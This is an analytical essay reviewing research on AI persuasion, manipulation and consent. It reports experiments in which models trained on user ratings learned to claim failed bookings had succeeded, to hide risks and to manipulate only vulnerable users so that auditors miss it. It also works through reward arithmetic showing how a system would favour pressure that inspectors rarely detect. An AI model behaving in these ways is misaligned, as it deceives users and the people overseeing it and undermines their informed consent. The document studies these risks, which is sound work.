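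The researchers also trained a small, freely available model on examples of successful persuasion, and it became as persuasive as much larger models, or more so. So anyone who wants a persuasive chatbot may be able to make one fairly cheaply, not just the few companies with the biggest models.

The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. AISI points out that this does not mean false claims persuade better than true ones. A model that keeps adding claims may run out of accurate ones. The later experiments with debaters and canvassers fit that explanation, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Participants also seem to have had little idea which claims were false. Whether they felt that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

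Getting caught lying usually hurts a persuader, but people mostly didn't catch these models' lies. This matters for consent because a lie about something important can invalidate an agreement, and a person who doesn't notice the lie won't know they have reason to complain.

### Manipulating more without getting more

None of these experiments was designed to separate manipulation from honest persuasion, but a Google DeepMind team tried to do so in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The team treated how often a model manipulates and how well it gets results as separate questions. They ran nine studies using Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

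Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of the participants read cards that favored one side. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions not to deceive anyone. The rest talked to a model with the same kind of goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, so the researchers looked for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, exaggerated fears and false urgency.

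In the policy conversations, another AI model, acting as judge, found at least one of these tactics in 30.3 percent of replies from the model with instructions to manipulate. It also found them in 8.8 percent of replies from the model that merely had a goal. The two models' results were much closer:

| What participants agreed to do | After one-sided cards | After a model with a goal | After a model told to manipulate |
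|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition on the favored side | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donate to a group on the favored side | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Stake a bonus on their investment plan | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Give up part of a bonus to try a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The two models did not differ on any of these acts by more than chance would explain. Both got significantly more people to sign petitions and stake their bonuses than the cards did, but not to donate or try supplements. However, explicit manipulation changed some beliefs more often, especially beliefs about supplements. The charities and products were fictitious, but participants thought they were spending real money.

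The researchers also found that people who heard appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs, and that no tactic was significantly associated with what people did. We can't conclude that guilt backfires, because a model might resort to it when someone is already resisting.

Counting manipulative phrases would therefore be a poor way to predict how many people a chatbot will get to agree. It matters more for consent that agreement rates are also a poor way to tell how manipulative a chatbot is. Two chatbots can get the same number of people to agree even if one appeals to guilt three times as often as the other.

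A smaller experiment had a similar result about tactics but a more worrying one about influence. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as what to buy or how to handle a conflict. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants talked to an AI that tried to help them. Others talked to an AI that secretly tried to steer them toward a harmful option, and in some of these cases the AI was given a list of psychological tactics to use.

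In the emotional problems, people moved toward a harmful option in about 42 percent of cases after talking to either manipulative AI, compared with 13 percent after talking to the helpful one. In the financial problems, the figure was around 60 percent for the manipulative AIs and roughly 30 percent for the helpful one (the paper gives both 28.3 and 35.8). The list of tactics made almost no difference to these rates. At least three-quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative AI said it had been helpful.

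The manipulative AIs' rates were roughly 30 points above the helpful one's, whereas in the DeepMind studies no act in the table was more than about 10 points more common after talking to a model than after reading the cards. The difference is probably due in part to the choices in the experiment with manipulative AIs being hypothetical, so that participants lost nothing by choosing badly. That experiment also had no group that decided without AI, so part of the gap may come from the helpful AI's good advice. Still, both experiments suggest that the goal someone gives an AI matters more than the tactics, so a company could tell its chatbot never to use guilt or false urgency and still get most of the agreement it wanted.

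### Chatbots with nothing to sell

An AI that isn't trying to persuade anyone may have little effect on what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a £97 lottery and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT first, some with another participant, and some with nobody. ChatGPT was told to give advice but was not given a side to take.

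Participants found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But they pledged an average of about £26 after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a person, and £30 without talking to either. These differences were not statistically significant, though the final sample of 572, which included the human advisers, may have been too small to detect a shift of a few pounds.

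The reason may be that the AI mostly went along with people. It endorsed what they were planning to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for the human advisers. When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it didn't always suggest an amount, but when it did, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers suggested. So we can't predict how a chatbot will influence people by asking it what it would do, or measure that influence by asking how convincing it was.

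### Do warnings help?

If people don't notice what a chatbot is doing, someone could tell them. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a program that monitors a conversation and warns the user when it detects a dark pattern, such as flattery or favoritism toward a brand. They tested it on 150 people who planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with an AI that used these tricks.

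Without any warning, people followed 71.7 percent of the AI's slanted recommendations. Warnings at the moment of the trick lowered this to 53.7 percent. Explaining the tricks beforehand did not significantly help, and neither did making people write a response before they could continue. Each group had only about 30 people, so the study may have been too small to detect a benefit from these two methods. It also had no group with an honest AI, so people may have followed some of the recommendations even without the tricks.

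Surprisingly, the successful warnings didn't make people better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80 percent never did. Flattery had the highest compliance rate, at 77 percent, and people flagged it only 4 percent of the time. The warnings may have made people more cautious in general without teaching them what to be cautious about.

Some evidence supports warning people in advance when the subject is politics. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which randomly chosen people saw a general warning before they talked to an AI that tried to persuade them. In one of the studies, some of them were also told what that particular AI was trying to do. A company could easily disclose this information, which the models in the petition experiments were instructed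 to hide.

Even so, warnings may not help much. The students with the phones knew they could refuse, and most still didn't. A warning helps someone who hasn't realized that a chatbot is being used to get something from them, but it helps less if they already know and find it hard to say no.

### What nobody has tested

Nearly everyone in these experiments was paid to take part, so they had a reason to stay in the conversation for ten minutes. Most people would close a chat window that started lecturing them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage at all may be the main obstacle to using AI for persuasion. But some chatbots don't face that obstacle, because people already talk to them every day about their work, health and relationships.

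The experiments also tested only short conversations with an AI that participants had no history with, rather than one they had confided in for a year. Repeated conversations might keep the effects from fading, or people might learn to discount what the AI says. All the conversations were in writing. A voice might bring back some of the awkwardness of refusing a person, in which case the figures for text would be too low for spoken conversations.

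A larger gap is that the studies asked people for only a signature, 21 pence or a share of a small bonus, which are much smaller commitments than surgery, a loan or a house sale. People probably resist more when more is at stake, but the evidence is mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a trial with 6,474 participants in which up to 79 percent followed a chatbot's advice about health, careers or relationships after a twenty-minute conversation, and more than 60 percent did so when the stakes were high. But those people wanted advice, and following it is different from agreeing to something that the chatbot's owner wants.

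Current evidence suggests that AI systems make people more likely to agree but don't come close to controlling their answers. In the DeepMind studies, six in ten people who talked to a model instructed to manipulate them still didn't sign its petition. But most of these experiments used models that are no longer the best available, and training can make even a small model much more persuasive, so the figures are more likely to underestimate what AI systems can do than to overestimate it.

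No experiment tested whether the agreement was valid. The researchers counted signatures, donations and changes of opinion, which at best measure assent. They could learn more without much difficulty by checking whether signers understood what they had signed, then revealing that the AI had a hidden goal, correcting anything false it had said, and offering to delete the signature. The 19.7 points would look like successful campaigning if almost everyone kept their name on the petition, but more like the drugged candy if half of them took it off.

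## What does a system do when it is rewarded for obtaining consent?

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers told a model to get people to agree. A company can produce the same behavior without that instruction by using reinforcement learning to reward a system for each yes. The system will tend to learn the easiest ways to get a yes, which often include pressure.

### What pressure pays

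Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to ask patients about an optional procedure. The system earns 10 points for each procedure that goes ahead with the patient's yes, and 0 if the patient refuses. Asking plainly costs it 1 point of time and effort, and 60 percent of patients agree. It can also press harder, for instance by asking again after a no or by mentioning how disappointed the doctor will be. That costs 1.5 points, and 95 percent agree. The expected values are:

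asking plainly: 0.60 × 10 − 1 = 5

pressing: 0.95 × 10 − 1.5 = 8

The system never acts unless the patient says yes. Its reward depends on a memory variable that records the patient's answer, which lets a utility function represent consent, yet pressing the patient earns more. The figures are invented, and few experiments have found an effect as large as 35 percentage points. But pressing takes only an extra half point off the reward, so it would earn more even if it persuaded only six more patients in every hundred.

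Now suppose the clinic deducts 20 points whenever it detects pressure. If it detects pressure with probability d, pressing scores 8 − 20d on average, which is more than the 5 points from not pressing as long as d is below 0.15. Staff who read one conversation in ten can't detect 15 percent of the pressure, even if they recognize it every time they see it.

If the clinic raised the penalty to 300 points, pressing would stop being worthwhile once inspectors caught more than 1 percent of cases. But inspectors also make mistakes, and if they wrongly flag 2 percent of plain requests, those requests lose an average of 6 points and end up with an average score of −1. The system then does best by asking nobody.

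A penalty also favors pressure that is hard to detect. Suppose inspectors catch 30 percent of blunt pressure but only 5 percent of a subtler approach, which costs the same and gets 85 percent of patients to agree. With the penalty back at 20, blunt pressure earns 2, asking plainly earns 5, and the subtle approach earns 6.

### Paying only for valid consent

The clinic could instead reward the system only for valid consent, but someone would then have to certify that the consent is valid. Suppose the certifier accepts every yes that follows a plain request. Pressure still earns the system more reward than a plain request if the certifier also accepts more than about 68 percent of the yeses that follow pressure.

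The bigger problem is that the system is now rewarded for certificates, so it learns to get them. If the certifier is a questionnaire that asks patients whether they felt pressured, the system gains by making them feel that they decided freely. This may not be hard. In one experiment, most people whom a manipulative AI steered toward bad choices said it had been helpful. If the certifier is another AI that reads transcripts, the system gains by using pressure that transcripts don't show, such as calling when the patient is likely to be tired.

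A certifier can't rely on the agreement rate either, since Akbulut and colleagues found that it is a poor measure of how manipulative a model has been. The certifier would also need a standard for which tactics invalidate consent, and philosophers and courts still disagree about that. Whoever trains the certifier therefore decides what the system may do to patients, and a clinic that profits from procedures has a reason to choose a lenient certifier.

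### When the system can change what people want

A system that deals with the same person for months can also change them so that they resist later requests less. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

Reinforcement learning normally assumes one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's *cognitive state*, written θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate events. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same person can therefore score the same action differently in different cognitive states.

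In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob scores being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0 and each step is scored by how Bob feels at the time, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 = 0 over two steps, 100 over three and 800 over ten. The original Bob would have scored those ten steps at −1,000 in total, and the converted Bob at +1,000.

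Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this *normatively ambiguous*, because no way of behaving is best according to every version of Bob. Recording his cognitive state in the system's memory doesn't help, since the designer still has to decide which version of Bob should judge the system's behavior.

Developers who use common training methods often make that decision without noticing. A recommender system that maximizes clicks over time counts each click according to the user's preferences at that moment, so it gains by turning users into people who click more. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare finished replies, so people judge each reply after it has affected them. A system scored entirely by Bob's final preferences can gain by converting him, even if there is only one step. The clinic's system has much the same incentive, because patients answer after it has influenced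 them.

Making the system shortsighted helps only partly. A system that plans just one step ahead can't plan to change someone gradually, and has less to gain from doing so. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of cases, where one irreversible change would make the person sufficiently easier to satisfy, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make that change. But a shortsighted system can also fail to account for the later harms of its influence. Clickbait gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later, and only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it.

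### Which self should count?

In another of their examples, Alice has health problems. She tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that and order her a burger. One might side with the earlier Alice, who planned for this, or with the Alice who is hungry now. The choice is harder if the assistant has spent the months in between soothing her worries about her health because this made her more satisfied. She ends up truly content, in a way that would have horrified her at the start.

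Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer could choose, and find a flaw in each:

| Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | The system can ignore every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | Early preferences get locked in, and the person may end up miserable |
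| The person they would have become without the system | The system can't help them grow beyond that, and may still influence them badly |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| The person right now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One chosen version, such as a better-informed one | Someone has to choose, and the system may still lead the person away from that version |
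| Every version, each of whom must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The third row is the most surprising, because a system that counts only people's original preferences can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If his assistant encourages him, he becomes a poet and then hates it. If only his original ambition counts, the assistant should keep him writing poetry forever.

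The last row comes closest to requiring consent, since it gives every version of the person a veto. In Bob's case, this leaves the system with nothing to do. That seems right for conspiracy theories, but the numbers would be the same if Bob were a shy man who dreads his first few choir rehearsals and then loves them. Most people would be much happier with a system that nudged him into singing. The designer therefore has to judge which influence is legitimate.

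Later work has mostly tried to supply that judgment. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes in a person's moral preferences, such as those that come from careful deliberation, and sometimes ignore illegitimate ones. To tell them apart, the AI has to know why the person's preferences changed, which the person's answers alone may not reveal. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalization but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually instills its own goals in users and then appears to serve their wishes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to whole populations.

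Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that giving every version of a person a veto is too cautious, because AI systems can't avoid influencing people. They propose that a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, within limits on how it may change that person. One limit concerns conflict between the person's short-term wants and long-term values. Another requires that the person would not reject what happened when looking back at the end.

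The second limit is open to circular endorsement, because the system may have turned the person into someone who endorses the result. Bob's endorsement after his conversion would easily satisfy it. A separate limit on how far a system may shift someone's beliefs might still protect him, but the designers would have to decide where to set it.

### What models learn from users' feedback

*Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum post from the GPT-3 era, warned that training on naive customer feedback would produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of training. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

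Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. When users treated the model as a therapist and wanted approval for drug use or violence, it learned to encourage them. When the booking tool failed while it was booking a trip, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, because users disliked hearing about errors. Sometimes it tried to talk users out of the trip instead.

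In a third setting, the closest to obtaining consent, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and gave better ratings afterward. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic, but it shows a model learning to hide material facts without anyone telling it to.

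They then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users, the vulnerable ones, reward harmful replies. Even when these were 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and behaved well with almost everyone else. This makes the behavior hard to catch. At that rate, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

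Neither remedy worked reliably. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the models' scores on standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and learned to steer users away from booking instead, much as a penalty for detected pressure favors the subtle approach in the clinic. Reading the models' private reasoning might not have helped much either, because it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user.

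Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, behaved similarly. The experiments used simulated users designed to reward bad behavior, so the results don't measure how often real feedback does. The 2 percent result matters most because one real user in fifty would plausibly reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used feedback from real users of Meta's chatbot, who can react to a message with a heart and do so about once in a thousand messages. Meta's researchers chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. They trained one model to predict hearts, then trained versions of Llama 3 to score well on that prediction as well as on helpfulness and safety.

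In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version that put the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them than one trained without them. Its tone was more positive and bubbly, but it scored worse on helpfulness and safety. The heart predictor also sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, since users seldom respond to a refusal with a heart. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began adding lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often give a heart at the end of a conversation.

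The model learned from ordinary users that a cheerful goodbye was an easy way to get a heart reaction without giving a better answer. This is hardly manipulation, and a heart reaction is not consent. The study didn't check whether the model treated some users worse than others.

### Taking away the incentive

As with the surgeon's reward machine, the simplest fix is to reward a respected refusal too. If either answer earned 10 points, asking plainly would be worth 9 points and pressing 8.5. The reward for a refusal could be a little lower, but below about 8.6 points, pressing would score higher again. However, rewarding both answers gives the system a reason to ask people about procedures that nobody wants. A company whose income depends on agreement also has little reason to reward refusals so generously.

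In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a more general method. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want that part to be like and deliberate influence can easily damage it. A person's preferences are an example. A *path-specific objective* rewards the system for the effects of its actions, except those that come about through changes to the delicate part.

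In their example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but someone is blocking the short path, and the robot can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. The path-specific objective scores the robot's plan as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the robot takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the robot will take the short path.

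In the clinic, the delicate part would be the patient's willingness. The designer would score every way of asking as if it had the same agreement rate as a plain request. Pressing would then score 0.60 × 10 − 1.5 = 4.5 points, less than the 5 points for asking plainly, so the system would have no incentive to press patients, even if nobody could detect it.

But the same calculation removes any reward for honest help. If a clear explanation reduces the score by 1.5 points and leads 80 percent of patients to agree, it also scores 4.5. The clinic would have to give the system a separate reason to inform people properly, and would have to know how patients would have answered a plain request. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone generally can't measure such effects when they unfold over several steps, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

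The main weakness is that a system with no incentive to change people may still change them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated news service whose users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. It slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy in the recommendations, but it couldn't stop the drift, which occurred even when the recommendations were random. The method is therefore safe only if unintended influence is mostly harmless. For example, a system with no incentive to radicalize users will still radicalize them if the articles they find most interesting happen to have that effect.

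### Judging by earlier preferences

A designer could also record what people want before the system talks to them and judge everything by that record. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a special case of their method, with the person's preferences frozen at the start. The designer would not have to guess how the person would have developed without the system's influence, and the converted Bob's enthusiasm would not count.

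The main weakness of using a person's original preferences as the standard is that people often have good reasons to change their minds. A patient may arrive determined to avoid surgery because she thinks it would keep her in the hospital for a month, then learn that she could go home the same day. Her informed consent would count as a failure by this standard. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and initially approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot that serves his original preferences would encourage those ways of thinking, although he might otherwise have come to question them.

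A patient's earlier preference is more useful for questioning a new yes than for overriding a new no. If she was firmly opposed and says yes after a long chat with the system, the clinic has good reason to have someone else check before going ahead. If she was in favor and now says no, the clinic has to stop, because people can withdraw consent.

### Rules about the means

Developers can also tell their models directly which kinds of influence to avoid. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It tells Claude not to manipulate people, which roughly means not exploiting their psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which OpenAI describes as its formal framework for how models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). *Sharing the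 latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of an earlier version, listed "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among its aims.

Unlike a path-specific objective, a rule of this kind allows honest persuasion. A model can tell the patient that she would be home the same day, which may well change her answer, but it isn't allowed to make her feel guilty for hesitating. The rule also doesn't require anyone to work out what she would have said without the model's influence.

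These documents have limited reach. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* page says that its models' behavior "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", and that some specialized models don't fully fit the document. OpenAI's announcement said that users and developers could override most of the Model Spec's guidelines, within limits OpenAI sets. A rule about tactics also doesn't restrict the goal, which mattered more than the tactics in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

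The main weakness of a written rule is that it affects a model only through training or through the model's tendency to follow it. If a developer forbids manipulation but also rewards the model each time a user consents, the rule has to outweigh the reward. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already had safety training when Williams and colleagues began their experiment, and a few rounds of training on users' ratings undid much of it.

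## Does consent keep its force when an AI can reliably obtain it?

Even if a developer got a model to follow its rules against manipulation, the model might become so good at honest persuasion that almost everyone said yes to it. Suppose a property company wants to buy the house that Ines inherited from her father, and its AI system can get nearly any owner to agree to nearly any sale. One could argue that her signature would be worthless:

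1. Consent has force because it gives people control over what others may do to them.
2. If an asker can choose words, timing and circumstances that make a yes nearly certain, the asker has that control.
3. If the asker has that control, the person who says yes does not.
4. Therefore, the yes permits nothing.

### Testing the premises

Philosophers disagree about why people have the power to consent, but most explain it largely in terms of control. Renée Bolinger puts more weight on having a clear public sign, but Ines's signature would be little use as a sign if the company could obtain it at will.

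Premise 3 is weaker. The company could make a yes nearly certain by offering Ines ten times what the house is worth. It would have chosen the input, but she would still be in control, because she would turn down a tenth of that price. To take control away from her, the company has to be able to get a yes even if the sale is bad judged by her own values and the actual facts.

The agreement rate matters less than whether people would refuse a bad offer. Suppose a company offers to buy 1,000 people's houses, and selling would be good for 300 of them by their own standards. When the company sends a plain letter, 297 of those 300 accept, and so do 7 of the other 700. A very persuasive AI system gets 99 percent of both groups to accept, or 297 and 693 owners. Almost everyone who accepts the letter has good reason to sell, but only 30 percent of those who accept through the system do. That is the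 same share as among all owners, so their answers no longer depend on whether they have reason to sell. The seven owners who were wrong to accept the letter have still made valid sales, because people can consent to a bad deal.

In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a man who decides to do something for his own reasons, unaware that someone is standing by to make him do it if he wavers. Similarly, Ines might accept a plain offer while the company's system is set to influence her if she hesitates. She could not have refused a bad offer, because the system would have intervened. But it didn't intervene, and she agreed using her own judgment. We should therefore ask whether the process that actually produced her answer would have led her to refuse a bad offer.

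An asker may also have this kind of control without wanting it. *Consent across power differentials*, a forum post, gives the example of a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and say in different environments. The babysitter wants to respect the child's wishes, but any environment the babysitter chooses will settle what the child says. If the babysitter tossed a coin instead, the child still wouldn't be making the choice. It would be better to pick the environment in which the child best understands the options, whatever the child then says. A system that can foresee Ines's answer to every wording could follow the same rule, though somebody else would have to check that it did.

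### Asking only people who will agree

Suppose the company's system studies 10,000 owners, predicts that 200 of them would accept a plain letter with a fair offer, and writes only to those 200. All of them accept, including Ines. If she had thought the offer was bad, she would have refused it, and the system would have predicted that and not written to her. Her consent is as good as anyone's. A predictable choice can still be free. Her friends could predict that she would never sell her dog for $50, and her refusal would still be her own.

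The system might also predict when a person will agree. On most evenings Ines would refuse, but on about one in fifty she misses her father so badly that she would sign anything to be rid of the house. A letter sent on a random evening has a 2 percent chance of success. A system that reads her messages and waits for the right evening succeeds every time, but on that evening she would have accepted a terrible offer too. People also wait until a friend is in a good mood to ask for a favor, but this is usually harmless because the friend can still turn down an unreasonable request.

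### Giving only true and relevant reasons

Suppose the system may tell Ines only things that are true and relevant. There are 40 such facts about the sale, half for it and half against, and the system picks the 12 most likely to persuade her. Even if the sale were bad for her, some true facts would favor it, and the system would pick those. Disclosure rules prevent the crudest version of this, since the company has to mention the drawbacks it knows she would want to hear about. But a system that mentions all 40 facts can still choose their order and which ones to illustrate with a story about her father.

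Some philosophers would call this manipulation even though every statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Moti Gorin's definition of manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", which need not bypass anyone's rationality. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, prefers a criterion of indifference, under which manipulators need not want to mislead anyone, only not care whether their methods show people good reasons. Many salespeople would meet this criterion, as would a system that uses true facts only because they get signatures.

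A practical check would be to give the same system the same 40 facts and the opposite goal, to stop owners like Ines from selling. If it succeeds just as reliably, limiting it to true facts did not constrain the outcome, and her answer depends on which goal the company chose. If it mostly fails, the facts probably favor a sale. In the same way, a good mathematics teacher can convince nearly every student of Pythagoras's theorem but could not use valid arguments to convince them that it is false, so the teacher's reliable success does not undermine the students' own judgment.

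### Many small steps

The system could instead begin by asking Ines to let a surveyor value the house. Then it asks her to let the company store her father's furniture, then to accept a small loan against the house to pay for repairs. It makes 20 requests, each reasonable given the one before, and owners agree to each 99 percent of the time. About 82 percent of owners agree to all 20 and sell, though only 5 percent would have agreed to a sale at the start.

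By the last request, selling may be Ines's best option, because she can't afford the loan. She would have refused that request, and perhaps every earlier one, if it had been bad for her. But she would also have refused the whole sequence, and nobody asked her about it. The company knew where the steps led and that she would care, but it didn't tell her. Its silence plausibly invalidates her consent to the steps that closed off her alternatives. Friendships and marriages also grow by small steps, but usually neither person is hiding where they lead.

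The case is harder to judge if nobody at the company planned this. The system may have learned in training that small requests lead to sales, without any employee noticing. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the general problem of how to evaluate influence that no identifiable human intention explains. The company can't disclose a tactic it doesn't know about, but it could still keep records and tell Ines that 82 percent of the owners who let the surveyor in end up selling.

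### Changing what counts as manipulation

Suppose Ines has also used the company's AI assistant every day for a year. It has gradually persuaded her that making someone feel guilty is just honesty between friends, and that consulting her brother before a big decision shows a lack of confidence. Then the assistant makes her feel guilty for leaving the house empty, and she signs. If someone asks whether it manipulated her, she sincerely says no, though a year ago she would have said yes.

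Whether she would have refused a bad sale by her own standards depends on whether we use her current standards or the ones she held before the system changed them. Her current standards don't count the guilt trip as a problem, but only because of that change. There is some evidence that AI can change such standards. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), conversations with a chatbot shifted people's moral judgments in a chosen direction, and the shift was still there 14 days later. The researchers did not test judgments about manipulation, but those are moral judgments too.

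The sensible default is to use the standards Ines had before they changed, for the same reason that we wouldn't trust gratitude produced by a drug. But people can have good reasons to revise their standards, as they can to change their preferences. To judge whether she had good reasons, we could ask who profits from the change and whether people who have never talked to the system find the reasons for it convincing.

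Ines's verdict is a weak check even if her standards haven't changed. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that when an AI agent argues for a particular outcome, personalizing the agent can change people's decisions without changing how they rate it. It also cites an experiment in which the models that shared people's opinions seemed most persuasive to them but changed their opinions least.

### Advertisers, parents and experts

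Singling out AI may seem unfair, since people influence one another's consent all the time, and the usual comparison is advertising. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire", but the philosopher Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that it very seldom manipulates anyone, and Michael Phillips later collected evidence that its critics vastly overestimate its power. These are good arguments for advertising, but they rest largely on its being weak, so they can't defend a system that gets a yes from 99 percent of people.

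Upbringing is a much more powerful influence, yet adults can still give valid consent. But parents don't usually raise a child to get their consent to one particular thing. When a mother does persuade her adult son to hand over his savings, courts may look closely at whether she abused his trust. Experts also get very high rates of agreement, and a patient who always follows her surgeon's advice can still validly consent. A good surgeon sometimes advises against operating, so the patient's consent still depends on whether the operation is a good idea.

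Scale doesn't affect whether Ines has validly consented, although people who think AI is different often point to it. Her signature is just as valid if a million other owners had the same conversation. Scale does matter a great deal to society, though it is hard to say in which direction. *The Ethics of Generative AI* discusses the threat of "hypersuasion", the philosopher Luciano Floridi's term for influence that is irresistible yet cheap to deploy widely. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes researchers who think that AI able to out-persuade experts could concentrate influence among people who already have power, or could help small charities and people without lawyers if it became cheap enough.

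Unequal ability matters more, because Ines can't check the work of a system that understands her much better than she understands it. Still, surgeons know far more than their patients, and we manage that with professional duties and second opinions.

The strongest reply is that Ines may lack independent sources of information. The son in the earlier example can talk to his friends, and a customer sees advertisements from rival companies. But if one system summarizes Ines's news, recommends her lawyer and drafts her messages to her brother, nobody else is in a position to notice that something has gone wrong. An AI could have this effect without being superhumanly persuasive.

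### Agreeing to be influenced

People sometimes want an AI system to put pressure on them. Suppose Ines wants to stop smoking and tells an assistant to nag her, make her feel guilty, and flatter her after each day she doesn't smoke. Three months later, the assistant makes her feel guilty enough to throw away her last pack. This seems fine because she chose the goal and the tactics, she can call off the pressure, and nobody is using it to get something from her.

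Earlier consent can't make later consent valid if it has the same defect. The property company might say that Ines also agreed to its methods when she accepted its terms. But if its system used those methods to get her to accept the terms, she would have needed to agree to them earlier still, and that agreement would raise the same question.

This regress stops if she gave one of her consents before the system had any influence on her, or if some ways of asking need no prior consent. Plain questions and honest answers must need none, or nobody could ask anyone for anything. So people can agree to be influenced, provided the system gets their agreement using only methods that don't need prior consent.

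Such an agreement has limits. Permission to use guilt about smoking doesn't cover guilt about a house. It probably also couldn't cover influence strong enough to remove Ines's wish to withdraw, because she would keep the right to stop but never use it. To guard against this, she could let a friend end the arrangement, preferably one who doesn't use the same assistant.

### Advice, delay and review

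*Artificial Influence* (2023) considered bans on persuasive AI, requirements that AI systems identify themselves, truthful AI, and legal remedies, and concluded that none would be a complete safeguard.

Telling people that an AI is trying to persuade them does surprisingly little to reduce its influence. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments, with 2,012 participants, in which AI models tried to steer shoppers toward sponsored products. When the researchers warned participants and labeled the sponsored products, the models' success rate fell from about 61 percent to 55.5 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant. Nearly two in three participants still couldn't identify which products the AI had promoted.

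An independent adviser can do more than a label. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords considered wives who had put up the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. It expected banks to make sure that a solicitor had explained the risks to the wife without her husband in the room. Ines could likewise talk to an adviser, perhaps another AI, without the company's system taking part. Koralus, an Oxford philosopher, expects people to increasingly need AI agents to help them make choices and even identify which questions to consider. An AI adviser could read a year of conversations with the company's system in seconds, but it would have to come from somebody who gains nothing from the sale.

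*Annie, Are You Okay?* suggests asking users what evidence would justify changing their decision. If Ines wrote down beforehand what would make her refuse to sell, she or her adviser could later check whether any of it had turned out to be true. She could still change her mind for a good reason, but she would notice that she had changed it.

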